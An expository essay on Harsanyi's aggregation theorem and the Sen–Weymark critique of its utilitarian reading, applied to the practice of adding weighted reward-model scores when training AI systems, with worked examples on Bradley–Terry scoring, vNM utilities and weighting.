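# Harsanyi's theorem, its critics, and weighted sums of reward-model scores

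## What are reward scores, and what does Harsanyi's theorem say about adding utilities?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, called a reward score, to each response an AI system might make to a prompt. Developers train reward models on comparisons in which people or other AI systems pick the better of two responses. They then use the scores to train the AI system to produce responses that score highly. Developers often judge responses on more than one objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and may train a separate reward model for each. Because they then need a single number to train on, they usually multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results.

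Economists and moral philosophers have argued for much longer about a similar sum, in which each number represents how well things go for a different person. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that if individuals and society rank risky options consistently, and society is indifferent wherever every individual is, then society's ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Whether this result supports adding reward scores depends on how the scores arise and on what the theorem assumes.

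### From comparisons to scores

A rater sees a prompt and two responses to it, and chooses one. The record of that choice contains no number, only a chosen response and a rejected one. Developers turn a large collection of such records into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each response $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$ greater than zero, and the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $i$'s share of the two strengths:

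$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a model that can output any number. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ removes the restriction and gives the form that reward models use:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. For example, scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3.

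The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer. It reads the prompt and a response, and the extra layer converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. In training, the model scores both responses in a pair, and the developers compute a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

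The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points, 0.69 if the two responses are level, and 2.13 if the chosen response trails by two points. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. This is equivalent to finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

### The weighted sum

Suppose there are $K$ objectives, each with its own reward model. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the weighted sum is

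$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are the weights. Engineers also know this as linear scalarization. Take a user who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One response lists the combinations and the gases they give off. It scores 2.0 for helpfulness and −1.0 for harmlessness. Another gives only a general warning and scores 0.5 and 1.0. With both weights at 1, the detailed answer gets a total of 1.0 and the warning gets 1.5, so training favours the warning. If the developers double the weight on helpfulness, the totals become 3.0 and 2.0, and training favours the detailed answer.

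Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how responses are ranked, so only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. Each ratio sets a fixed rate of exchange between two scores. With weights of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, a one-point gain in helpfulness makes up for a two-point loss in harmlessness, whether the response is perfectly safe or already alarming. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes simple weighted averages as common practice and criticises them for this fixed rate, which can give the same total to two responses with quite different ratings for help and harm.

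A developer could combine two scores into one number in many other ways, such as multiplying them, taking the lower one, or making them positive and adding their logarithms. Harsanyi's theorem is attractive because its conditions imply a sum even though none of them mentions addition.

### Utilities from lotteries

The conditions concern lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of sun. A sure thing counts as a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1.

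In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get numbers from a ranking of lotteries if the ranking satisfies certain axioms. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four. *Completeness* means that for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. *Transitivity* means that for any lotteries A, B and C, if A ranks no lower than B and B ranks no lower than C, A also ranks no lower than C. *Independence* means that mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change which of them is better. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". *Continuity* means that if a lottery lies between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. This rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability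 could balance them.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use fruit to show how utilities are assigned. Someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries and apples in between. A banana is assigned 1 and a coconut 0. To find the strawberry's utility, we compare a strawberry for certain with a lottery that yields a banana with probability $s$ and a coconut otherwise. By continuity, some value of $s$ makes the two equally good, and this value is the strawberry's utility. We can suppose that it is 0.7 and that the same procedure gives an apple 0.3.

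Suppose a coin toss decides between a strawberry and an apple. The independence axiom lets us replace each fruit with the banana-or-coconut lottery that is just as good. This gives a single lottery in which the chance of a banana is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$. So the coin toss has utility 0.5, the average of the utilities of its two outcomes. The same substitution works for any lottery, so a lottery's utility is its expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

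Von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities are numbers assigned to outcomes so that ranking lotteries by their expected value matches the person's own ranking. The vNM theorem is a representation theorem, a proof that an ordering with certain properties can be described by numbers of a certain form. It does not imply that the person calculates anything. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, stresses that the condition is purely behavioural, meaning that the person chooses as if maximising some quantity.

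The choice of 0 for a coconut and 1 for a banana was arbitrary. We could instead assign 10 to the coconut and 30 to the banana. The strawberry is still as good as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, so its utility is now $10 + 0.7 \times 20 = 24$. Once we choose utilities for the coconut and the banana, every other utility is fixed. In general, if $U$ is a vNM utility for a ranking, the other vNM utilities for that ranking are exactly the functions $aU + b$ with $a$ positive. The number $b$ moves the zero and $a$ changes the size of the unit.

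After any other stretching, expected values no longer always match the person's preferences between lotteries. Cubing the original numbers gives the coconut 0, the strawberry 0.343 and the banana 1, which keeps the fruits in the right order. But a lottery with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut now has an expected value of 0.6, above the strawberry's 0.343, even though the person prefers the strawberry.

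### Ordinal scales, cardinal scales and comparable units

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. For example, someone without a thermometer can rank three bowls of water from coldest to hottest by touch. The numbers 1, 2, 3 record that order, and 1, 50, 51 record it equally well.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are cardinal scales, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defines as scales on which ratios of differences have meaning, as well as order. Suppose a pan of water warms from 10 to 20 and then to 40 degrees Celsius. In Fahrenheit, the readings are 50, 68 and 104. The second rise is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit). Ratios of the readings themselves have no meaning, because they change with the scale: 40 is twice 20, but 104 is not twice 68.

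If thermometers with unmarked units are in two rooms, and the kitchen reading rises by 10 and the bedroom reading by 15, we can't tell which room warmed more. If the kitchen thermometer is in Celsius and the bedroom one in Fahrenheit, the kitchen did, since 10 Celsius degrees are 18 Fahrenheit degrees. Each scale is cardinal on its own, but comparing them also requires unit comparability, which means that a difference on one scale has to be the same size as some definite difference on the other. The zeros need not match, which is why we can compare a rise in Celsius with a rise in kelvin. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, state the condition formally: one may replace each person's utility $u_i$ with $\alpha_i + \beta u_i$, where the shift $\alpha_i$ can differ from person to person but the stretch $\beta$ has to be the same for everyone.

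The vNM construction gives each person a utility scale that is cardinal in the sense that it fixes the ratios of utility differences. As Greaves points out, it does not make the units comparable between people, because it starts from each person's ranking separately. If bananas have utility 1 and coconuts have utility 0 for both Ann and Bob, we cannot tell from these numbers whether Ann would gain more than Bob from swapping a coconut for a banana.

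### The aggregation theorem

Take a fixed group of individuals and a finite set of outcomes. Each individual has an ordering of all the lotteries over these outcomes. There is also an overall ordering, which ranks the same lotteries all things considered. Harsanyi thought of the orderings as preferences, those of the individuals and those of society. Greaves treats them as rankings of what is better for each individual and what is better overall. The mathematics is the same either way. The theorem has three premises:

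1. Every individual ordering satisfies the vNM axioms.
2. The overall ordering satisfies the vNM axioms.
3. Pareto indifference holds: if every individual ordering is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the overall ordering.

Choose any vNM utility $U_i$ for each of the $n$ individuals and any vNM utility $U$ for the overall ordering. Then there are weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every lottery $p$,

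$$U(p) = b + a_1 U_1(p) + a_2 U_2(p) + \dots + a_n U_n(p).$$

Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign. As Hänni observes, an overall ordering that ranks lotteries by *minus* the sum of everyone's utility satisfies it, though hardly anyone would want such an ordering from an ethical theory. A stronger Pareto condition excludes it. Pivato states the different versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the overall ordering ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone finds it at least as good, we can choose weights that are all zero or more. The strong Pareto condition adds that if at least one individual also finds the first lottery strictly better, it is strictly better overall. We can then choose weights that are all positive. Harsanyi's 1955 argument used only the indifference version, though Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find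 the strong one suggested in a footnote there.

The phrase "one can choose" matters because the weights need not be unique. If Ann and Bob have identical utilities, a weight of 1 on each gives the same total as 3 on Ann and −1 on Bob. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* states that, for given utility functions, the weights are unique exactly when no individual's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

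The "individuals" can also be things other than people. Hänni lists European Union member states, one person's successive selves, rival moral theories and a set of virtues as candidates, but warns that for several of these it is far from obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies. The objectives that developers set for an AI system would be similar candidates.

### Why the sum comes out

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If one outcome becomes ten percentage points more likely and another ten points less likely, each person's expected utility changes by 0.1 times the difference between the two outcomes' utilities, whatever the original lottery was. So we only need to consider shifts of probability, which are lists of increases and decreases that add up to zero.

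By Pareto indifference, any shift in probabilities that leaves every individual's expected utility unchanged must also leave the overall expected utility unchanged. By a lemma of linear algebra, if a linear function is zero wherever a set of other linear functions are all zero, it is a weighted combination of them. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves the lemma by adding the other functions one at a time. Applying the lemma to the overall utility, with the individual utilities and the sum of the probabilities as the other functions, gives the formula. The sum of the probabilities is 1 for any lottery, so its coefficient is the constant $b$.

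Hänni proves the same idea geometrically, by writing the overall utilities of all the outcomes as a vector and splitting it into two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, and the second is a remainder orthogonal to the individual utilities and to the constant. Now suppose all outcomes are equally likely, and shift their probabilities slightly in the direction of the remainder. Every individual's expected utility stays the same, but the overall expected utility changes unless the remainder is zero. Pareto indifference forbids that change, so the remainder must be zero, and the overall utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

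An example with two people and three outcomes illustrates this. Ann can have a whole cake, Ann and Bob can share it, or Bob can have it all. Ann's utilities for these outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0.5 and 1. A fair coin toss for the whole cake gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, the same as sharing, so both are indifferent between the two. Pareto indifference then requires that the toss and sharing be equally good overall. If the overall utility is 3 when Ann gets the cake and 1 when Bob does, the toss has an expected overall utility of 2, so sharing must have an overall utility of 2 as well. These overall utilities are a weighted sum, three times Ann's utility plus once Bob's. They also equal 1 plus twice Ann's utility, with no weight on Bob's, because the two utilities add up to 1 in every outcome.

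Someone who cares about equality might want to rank sharing above the other two outcomes, giving sharing an overall utility of, say, 3 and each of the others 0. The coin toss would then be worth 0, even though Ann and Bob are both indifferent between it and sharing. Anyone who ranks the outcomes this way has to give up one of the theorem's premises.

The result changes if Bob's utility for sharing is 0.8. Ann is still indifferent between sharing and the coin toss, but Bob now prefers sharing, and no shift of probability leaves both of them indifferent. Pareto indifference therefore excludes no overall utility, and every overall utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The egalitarian's 0, 3, 0 is ten times Ann's utility plus ten times Bob's, minus 10. The perverse ranking 0, −3, 0, which puts sharing at the bottom, is also a weighted sum, with a weight of −10 on each. A stronger condition excludes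 it by requiring that whenever everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the overall ordering agrees. Ann and Bob both find sharing at least as good as the toss, so the overall ordering can't rank it lower.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that if the individuals' preferences are diverse enough, a linear combination of their utilities can express any vNM preference over the options. With $m$ outcomes there are $m-1$ independent ways of shifting probability, and requiring an individual to be indifferent removes at most one of them. Pareto indifference is therefore guaranteed to constrain the group's preference only when $m-1$ is larger than the number of individuals. With a handful of objectives and the enormous number of responses a language model could give, it would constrain the combined preference a great deal.

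The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* applies the argument to holidays instead of people. It assumes that the value of any holiday, or of a lottery between holidays, depends only on distance and duration, where the distance of a lottery between two trips is defined as the average of their distances. It also assumes that the value of a lottery is its expected value. A coin toss between staying at home and flying 10,000 kilometres must then be exactly as good as a guaranteed trip of 5,000 kilometres for the same length of time, so extra distance cannot have diminishing value. The post concludes that the theorem is a trick, in which innocent assumptions combine into a very demanding one. That seems too harsh on the theorem, but it is a fair warning about how the theorem is used. There is no reason to accept that only the average counts for kilometres, whereas for vNM utilities this holds by construction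 within each individual ordering, because expected utility captures everything in that ordering's ranking of lotteries. The argument for adding utilities then rests on Pareto indifference, which supports the sum only if the numbers being added really are vNM utilities.

Harsanyi's original proof had a gap because it relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace this assumption, which fails in the cake example because Ann and Bob cannot both have the whole cake. Later proofs do without it, so the theorem as stated above is sound, though the weights may not be unique.

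Harsanyi took the result as a defence of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Critics led by the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark deny that the utilities in the theorem measure welfare. AI researchers now cite the theorem to support adding rewards. For example, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify learning a reward function that adds up different users' utilities, but acknowledges in a footnote that its own utilities are defined over outcomes that are certain, not over lotteries.

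## Why do critics say the theorem is not about adding welfare?

Utilitarianism is a claim about welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for them. Harsanyi's theorem concerns vNM utilities, which come from rankings of lotteries. To get from the theorem to utilitarianism, Harsanyi needed the further premise that vNM utility measures welfare. His critics accept the proof but challenge this premise.

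Critics make three claims. Sen argued that vNM utilities predict choices between lotteries and need not measure welfare. Weymark argued that the axioms do not single out vNM utilities, so the sum in the theorem reflects an arbitrary choice about how to represent an ordering with numbers. The third claim is that even if vNM utility tracks each person's welfare perfectly, different people's utilities have no common unit, so the theorem supports some weighted sum of welfare, not necessarily the equally weighted sum that utilitarians use.

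### Predicting choices and measuring welfare

Sen set out his objection in an exchange with Harsanyi about equality. Some economists had considered measures of overall welfare that were not linear in individual welfare, so that an unequal distribution could count as worse than an equal one with the same total. In 1975 Harsanyi objected that anyone who accepts his theorem's premises must reject such measures. He thought that penalising differences in utility between people mistakenly treated utility like money. The value of a gamble for money can depend on how widely the payoffs vary as well as on their average. But the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, because those utilities already reflect the person's attitude to risk.

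In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Sen called vNM utilities "V-values" and accepted that, under the axioms, society's V-values are a linear combination of individuals' V-values. He denied ever proposing a non-linear function of V-values, which he thought would be "grotesque". But he argued that people who say overall welfare is not a linear function of individual welfare need not be talking about V-values. Although V-values help to predict choices under uncertainty, he wrote, "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only" when the subject is welfare.

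He illustrated this with an imaginary conversation about two people and two states of society, $x$ and $y$. One speaker, whom we can call the judge, assigns a welfare level to each person in each state. The judge also ranks lotteries over being one person or the other. These rankings satisfy the vNM axioms and yield the V-values.

| Position | Welfare | V-value |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 in $x$ | 2 | 4 |
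| Person 2 in $x$ | 5 | 7 |
| **Total for $x$** | **7** | **11** |
| Person 1 in $y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 in $y$ | 10 | 10 |
| **Total for $y$** | **10** | **10** |

The judge recommends $x$, which has less total welfare but a higher sum of V-values. The V-values include the judge's concern about distribution. Going from 0 to 2 units of welfare raises the V-value by 4, while going from 5 to 10 raises it by only 3. So the judge can add up V-values, as the axioms require, and still reject utilitarianism about welfare.

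In this example all the V-values come from one person's rankings. The same is true in another of Harsanyi's results, the Impartial Observer Theorem, where an observer judges society as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Sen remarked that the linear form then "asserts very little", since the value of a state of society is just the value of this equal-chance lottery. In 1986 he added that the theorem has no independent concept of individual utility of which social welfare turns out to be the sum. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) points out that Sen directed this comment at the Impartial Observer Theorem, but that it applies to the aggregation theorem too.

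The objection has somewhat less force against the aggregation theorem, which starts from people's own orderings. Pareto indifference connects these to an overall ordering that could have been quite different, so the sum is not true by definition. Sen thought the aggregation theorem was the more informative of the two, but he still called it "primarily a representation theorem", and in 1977 he wrote that it yields "only linearity".

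According to Sen, the theorem lacks a measure of welfare that exists before any adding is done. Bentham and other classical utilitarians had such a measure in mind, and it had nothing to do with risk. Their claim that the best outcome has the largest total was therefore substantive, and an egalitarian could deny it without contradiction. Sen thought that nobody could settle this moral question by defining utilities so that their only use is to be added.

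### An example in which the totals disagree

A person's vNM utility can also differ from their welfare in the aggregation theorem, where each person has their own ordering. Suppose that we can measure everyone's welfare in the same unit, and that each person's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare. In one outcome, Ann has 100 units of welfare and Bob has 0, so total welfare is 100 and the utilities sum to 10 + 0 = 10. In another, they have 36 units each, so total welfare is 72 and the utilities sum to 6 + 6 = 12. An overall ordering that follows the sum of utilities ranks the equal outcome higher, even though it contains less welfare.

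All the theorem's premises hold in this example. Ann and Bob each rank lotteries by their own expected utility. The overall ordering ranks lotteries by the expected sum of the two utilities, so it ranks two lotteries equally whenever Ann and Bob are both indifferent between them.

Changing the weights cannot reproduce the welfare total's ranking. That total puts 100 for Ann and 0 for Bob above 36 each, and it also puts 0 for Ann and 100 for Bob above 36 each. To match the first comparison, we would have to give Ann more than one and a half times Bob's weight, but to match the second, we would have to give Bob more than one and a half times Ann's.

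If vNM utility is the square root of welfare, a person is cautious about risks to their own welfare. Ann is indifferent between having 25 units for certain and a coin toss between 100 and 0, because each has an expected utility of 5, although the toss gives her 50 units on average. Adding the utilities turns this caution about risk into a priority for whoever is worse off. Raising a person's welfare from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05. This is what philosophers call prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If vNM utility were instead the square of welfare, adding utilities would favour inequality. The sum would be 10,000 for welfare levels of 100 and 0 but 7,200 for 60 each, even though the equal outcome has more total welfare.

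Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that a person's actual vNM utility depends on both their welfare and their attitude to risks to that welfare. Using a separate measure of welfare instead of utility, Dietrich finds that Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism.

In the square-root example, utility at least rises whenever welfare does. This always holds for outcomes that are certain if the individual orderings rank what is better for each person. But it can fail if the orderings are preferences, as Harsanyi thought. A father may prefer an outcome in which his daughter does well and he does badly, and his vNM utility will then be higher where his welfare is lower. Mongin and Pivato note that an objection of this sort applies beyond utilitarianism. It threatens any view on which overall goodness rises with individual welfare, whether or not the view adds welfare up.

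An invented example can show only that vNM utility *might* differ from welfare. Mongin and Pivato stress that showing the two do differ takes a further factual claim, which needs its own justification. They are unsure whether Sen meant to make that claim, and they accuse the fiercest critics of sliding from "might not measure welfare" to "cannot measure welfare". This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the debate has refuted Harsanyi's premise. But Harsanyi offered the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, so it was up to him to support the premise, and the possibility of a gap is enough to show that the theorem doesn't support it.

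### Sums, products and the choice of representation

Weymark (1991) expanded on Sen's criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, most distinctively with a point about how functions represent orderings. The vNM axioms only constrain which lotteries are at least as good as which others. A function represents this ordering if it assigns higher numbers to better lotteries, so any increasing transformation of the function also represents it.

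This is consistent with the fruit example, where cubing the utilities reversed the person's preference between a strawberry and a lottery, because there we cubed each fruit's utility before averaging. If we average first and then cube, the lottery's 0.6 becomes 0.216 and the strawberry's 0.7 becomes 0.343, so the strawberry still ranks higher. Mongin and Pivato warn that people often misread the vNM theorem as allowing us only to shift the zero and change the unit. Other changes are allowed too, but only these keep a lottery's number equal to the average of its outcomes' numbers.

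The same freedom applies to Harsanyi's sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin write the general form as

$$v = \varphi\left(\sum_i \varphi_i^{-1}(v_i)\right).$$

Suppose each person $i$ has a vNM utility $u_i$, in units that make the overall vNM utility $u$ the plain sum of the $u_i$. We can replace each $u_i$ with $v_i = \varphi_i(u_i)$, where $\varphi_i$ is any increasing function and may differ from person to person. We can also replace $u$ with $v = \varphi(u)$, where $\varphi$ is also increasing. The inverse function $\varphi_i^{-1}$ recovers $u_i$ from $v_i$, so $v = \varphi\left(\sum_i \varphi_i^{-1}(v_i)\right)$. This formula adds the recovered utilities over all the people, and $\varphi$ puts the sum on the new overall scale.

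Suppose every one of these functions is the exponential. Then $v_i = e^{u_i}$, the inverse is the natural logarithm, and for two people the formula becomes

$$v = e^{\ln v_1 + \ln v_2} = v_1 \times v_2.$$

If the two people's vNM utilities are 1 and 2, their sum is 3. On the new scales, their utilities are $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, and the overall number is the product, $e^3 \approx 20.1$. One economist could describe society as maximising a sum of utilities and another as maximising a product, and they would rank all lotteries the same way. Weymark concluded that we should attach no significance to whether the overall function is linear. It looks linear if we use vNM utilities to represent everyone's preferences, and in his words "the use of such representations is arbitrary".

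One might object that vNM utilities carry extra information because the ratios of their differences have meaning. Mongin and Pivato answer with a person who prefers an even chance of \$1,000 or nothing to \$500 for certain. In vNM utilities,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(1000) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(0) > U(500),$$

which we can rearrange as

$$U(1000) - U(500) > U(500) - U(0).$$

The second line only restates the person's attitude to one gamble, though it seems to show that the second \$500 would please them more than the first. Suppose the utilities of \$0, \$500 and \$1,000 are 1, 2 and 3.5. The differences are 1 and then 1.5. If we take the logarithm of every lottery's utility, we get a different representation of the same preferences, in which the differences are 0.69 and then 0.56. Now the first \$500 seems to matter more. The ratios of differences are fixed only if we require a lottery's number to be the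 average of its outcomes' numbers, and Weymark asks why a measure of welfare should have that property. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) says that he and Sen object that vNM theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusions require cardinal utility.

Sen's and Weymark's points are related, but answering one does not answer the other. Someone could give a good reason to prefer vNM utilities to their transformations, such as the convenience of working with averages, without showing that vNM utilities measure welfare.

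Weymark's argument doesn't make the theorem empty either. Mongin and Pivato point out that under a sum, trade-offs within a group do not depend on how anyone outside it is doing, and that this remains true after any change of scale. For example, if Ann's number rises from 2 to 3 while Bob's falls from 4 to 3, their product rises from 8 to 9, so the change is an improvement under the product rule whatever positive number a third person, Cara, has. Under a rule that ranks outcomes only by the lowest number, the same change is an improvement if Cara has 5, because the lowest number rises from 2 to 3, but it makes no difference if she has 1. The theorem's premises exclude the lowest-number rule on any choice of scales. Mongin and Pivato think this would be a major insight into social welfare if the utilities had a welfare interpretation, which brings back Sen's objection.

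### Equal weights

Suppose that Sen's and Weymark's worries can be answered, and that each person's vNM utility is cardinally equivalent to their welfare, meaning that ratios of utility differences match ratios of welfare differences for that person. The sum of utilities can still rank outcomes differently from the sum of welfare.

Suppose Ann's best outcome is 60 units of welfare above her worst, and Bob's is 20 units above his. A natural choice of utility scales assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. One policy would raise Ann's welfare by 6 units, and another would raise Bob's by 4. On these scales, Ann would gain 0.1 and Bob 0.2, so the policy for Bob has the higher unweighted sum of utilities, although the policy for Ann adds more welfare. To recover the welfare gains, we would have to multiply Ann's utility gain by 60 and Bob's by 20. Those weights depend on comparing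 Ann's welfare with Bob's, and the theorem's premises don't include such a comparison.

So even with cardinal equivalence, the theorem leads to *weighted* utilitarianism, the view that overall goodness is a weighted sum of people's welfare, with weights that may differ from person to person. Greaves accepts this criticism, although she rejects Sen and Weymark's main argument. She adds that if welfare has no common unit across people, unweighted utilitarianism isn't a coherent claim, and the weighted version is the most that anyone could prove.

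The theorem's weighted sum is still a sum, but it can count one person a thousand times as much as another, so it leaves out the part of utilitarianism that makes it impartial. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, observes that hardly anyone in ethics or political philosophy has defended unequal weights. Bentham gave every person a weight of 1, and those who prefer average utility give each person $1/n$ in a population of $n$.

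Harsanyi knew in 1955 that the weights depend on how we scale the utilities, and he accepted that different observers might weight people differently. He later proposed choosing scales that make all the weights equal, which is always possible when the weights are positive. If the formula is $3U_1 + U_2$, we can define a new utility for the first person as $3U_1$ and write a plain sum. But the first person's preferences still count as much as before, and Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies interpreting the new scales as equal treatment.

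In 1986, Sen asked for a stronger axiomatic argument, one in which the weights do not depend on people's particular utility functions and every weight is 1. Mongin meets the first requirement. His version of the theorem covers every possible list of individual vNM utility functions instead of a single one, and adds the condition that the overall ranking of two options depends only on the utilities people get from those two. The same weights then apply to every list, and they are unique except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number.

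If the weights are the same for every list of utility functions, then changing Bob's scale from 0–1 to 0–10 makes him count for ten times as much. That makes sense only if the size of the unit already meant something when we wrote down his utilities, so the comparison between Ann and Bob has to come from outside the vNM construction. Equal weights also require the separate assumption that the overall ordering treats people symmetrically.

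### Harsanyi's reply to Sen

Harsanyi answered Sen in a 1977 rejoinder, whose main passage Greaves quotes. Harsanyi argued that if individual choices and social policy both satisfy the axioms, Sen would have us act as good utilitarians and choose the policy that maximises a linear combination of people's vNM utilities. We would use vNM utility to represent each person's interests in the formula, but refuse to call it that person's welfare. Harsanyi called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" and could not see what we would gain by it.

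He was right that the choice of words makes no difference to the policy. People who accept the theorem's premises and agree on the weights will rank policies the same way, whatever they call the numbers. But whether they are acting as utilitarians depends on what the numbers measure. In the square-root example, the formula selects 36 units of welfare for each person over 100 for one and 0 for the other, while a classical utilitarian would choose the reverse. If we can measure welfare apart from choices between lotteries, then people who follow the formula in this example are prioritarians, and calling their utilities "welfare" would disguise that.

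Harsanyi's remark about representing people's interests has a similar weakness. A vNM utility represents which lotteries are better for a person, or which they prefer. Harsanyi needed it to represent *how much* better as well, but in his reply he assumes that it does. He also refers to a given linear combination without explaining where the weights come from.

The reply would succeed if there were no measure of welfare apart from vNM utility, because the square-root example would then describe nothing. Harsanyi did not argue in the passage that there is no such measure, but Sen did little to rule it out. In Sen's imaginary conversation, the judge arrives at the welfare figures by introspection. When the other speaker objects that they bear no relation to observed behaviour, the judge answers that the vNM numbers for being one person or another don't either. By that test the welfare figures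 are no worse than the vNM numbers, but the answer does not explain what would make 5, and not 7, the correct figure for someone's welfare.

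## Can the missing link between utility and welfare be supplied?

Much of the later work on Harsanyi's theorem is about what could make one figure for someone's welfare correct and another wrong. Some philosophers argue that amounts of welfare had no exact meaning until decision theory gave them one, so there was no other definite measure for vNM utility to differ from. Fleurbaey and Mongin start from a separate measure of welfare and prove that, under certain conditions, it has to match vNM utility. Other writers accept that welfare and vNM utility differ and work out what Harsanyi's sum then adds up.

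### Broome on quantities of good

The philosopher John Broome distinguishes a person's good, or welfare, from their vNM utility, though people often describe him as simply equating the two. The claim that they agree is then a hypothesis that needs support. Dietrich notes that Broome calls it Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people should maximise their expected welfare rather than their expected wealth. In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (2008), Broome called the complaint that vNM utility need not measure a person's good the "standard objection" to Harsanyi. He defends Harsanyi against this objection, as Daskal points out in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (2015), but criticises other parts of Harsanyi's argument.

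Utilitarians need to know how much better one outcome is than another, but the defence begins with Broome's doubt, quoted by Greaves, that "we have a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative". He suggests that two kinds of judgement could give such a concept its meaning. The first is about risk. Suppose a quiet career is exactly as good for Ann as a coin toss between fame and obscurity. On Broome's suggestion, that is what we mean when we say that fame is better than the quiet career by as much as the quiet career is better than obscurity. The second is about trade-offs between people. If it would be neither better nor worse overall for Ann to lose one thing and Bob to gain another, then her loss and his gain are equal amounts of good.

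Harsanyi's theorem shows that if its premises hold, the utilities that rank each person's lotteries, once weighted, also determine the trade-offs between people. These two kinds of judgement could have required different numbers. Because one set fits both, we have more reason to think that vNM utility measures amounts of good than we would from judgements about risk alone.

Some familiar disagreements become hard to state if two benefits are the same size only when they count equally overall. Prioritarians, for example, couldn't consistently say that a benefit of a given size matters more when its recipient is worse off. Sen could fairly reply that utilitarianism has once again become true by definition.

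Broome also concludes that if overall goodness trades Ann's gains against Bob's at a definite rate, then their gains are comparable, so the theorem yields comparisons between people without assuming them. Jacob Nebel disagrees in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), where he argues that the weights can carry units of their own, as prices do. A shop can add the price of apples, charged in pounds per kilogram, to the price of milk, charged in pounds per litre, without implying that some quantity of apples is the same amount of food as a litre of milk. In the same way, weights could convert each person's good into overall good even if no amount of Ann's good equalled any amount of Bob's. Part of this dispute is about what a comparison is. The theorem yields comparisons if two gains are equal whenever they count equally overall, but not if they have to be equal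 independently of what they contribute to overall good.

By 2005, when Weymark replied to Broome, several defenders of Harsanyi had turned to measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent features of things. Just as the lengths of two rods add when we lay them end to end, the expected utilities of two lotteries average when we mix them. A defender might say that vNM utility is the right scale because it mirrors how lotteries combine. Weymark accepts that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he denies that their proposal gives a normatively compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal.

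The example of rods shows why a match between numbers and structure may not be enough. We could record a rod of length $x$ as $e^x$, and laying rods end to end would then correspond to multiplying their numbers. We add lengths because it is convenient, and averaging utilities may be only a convenience too.

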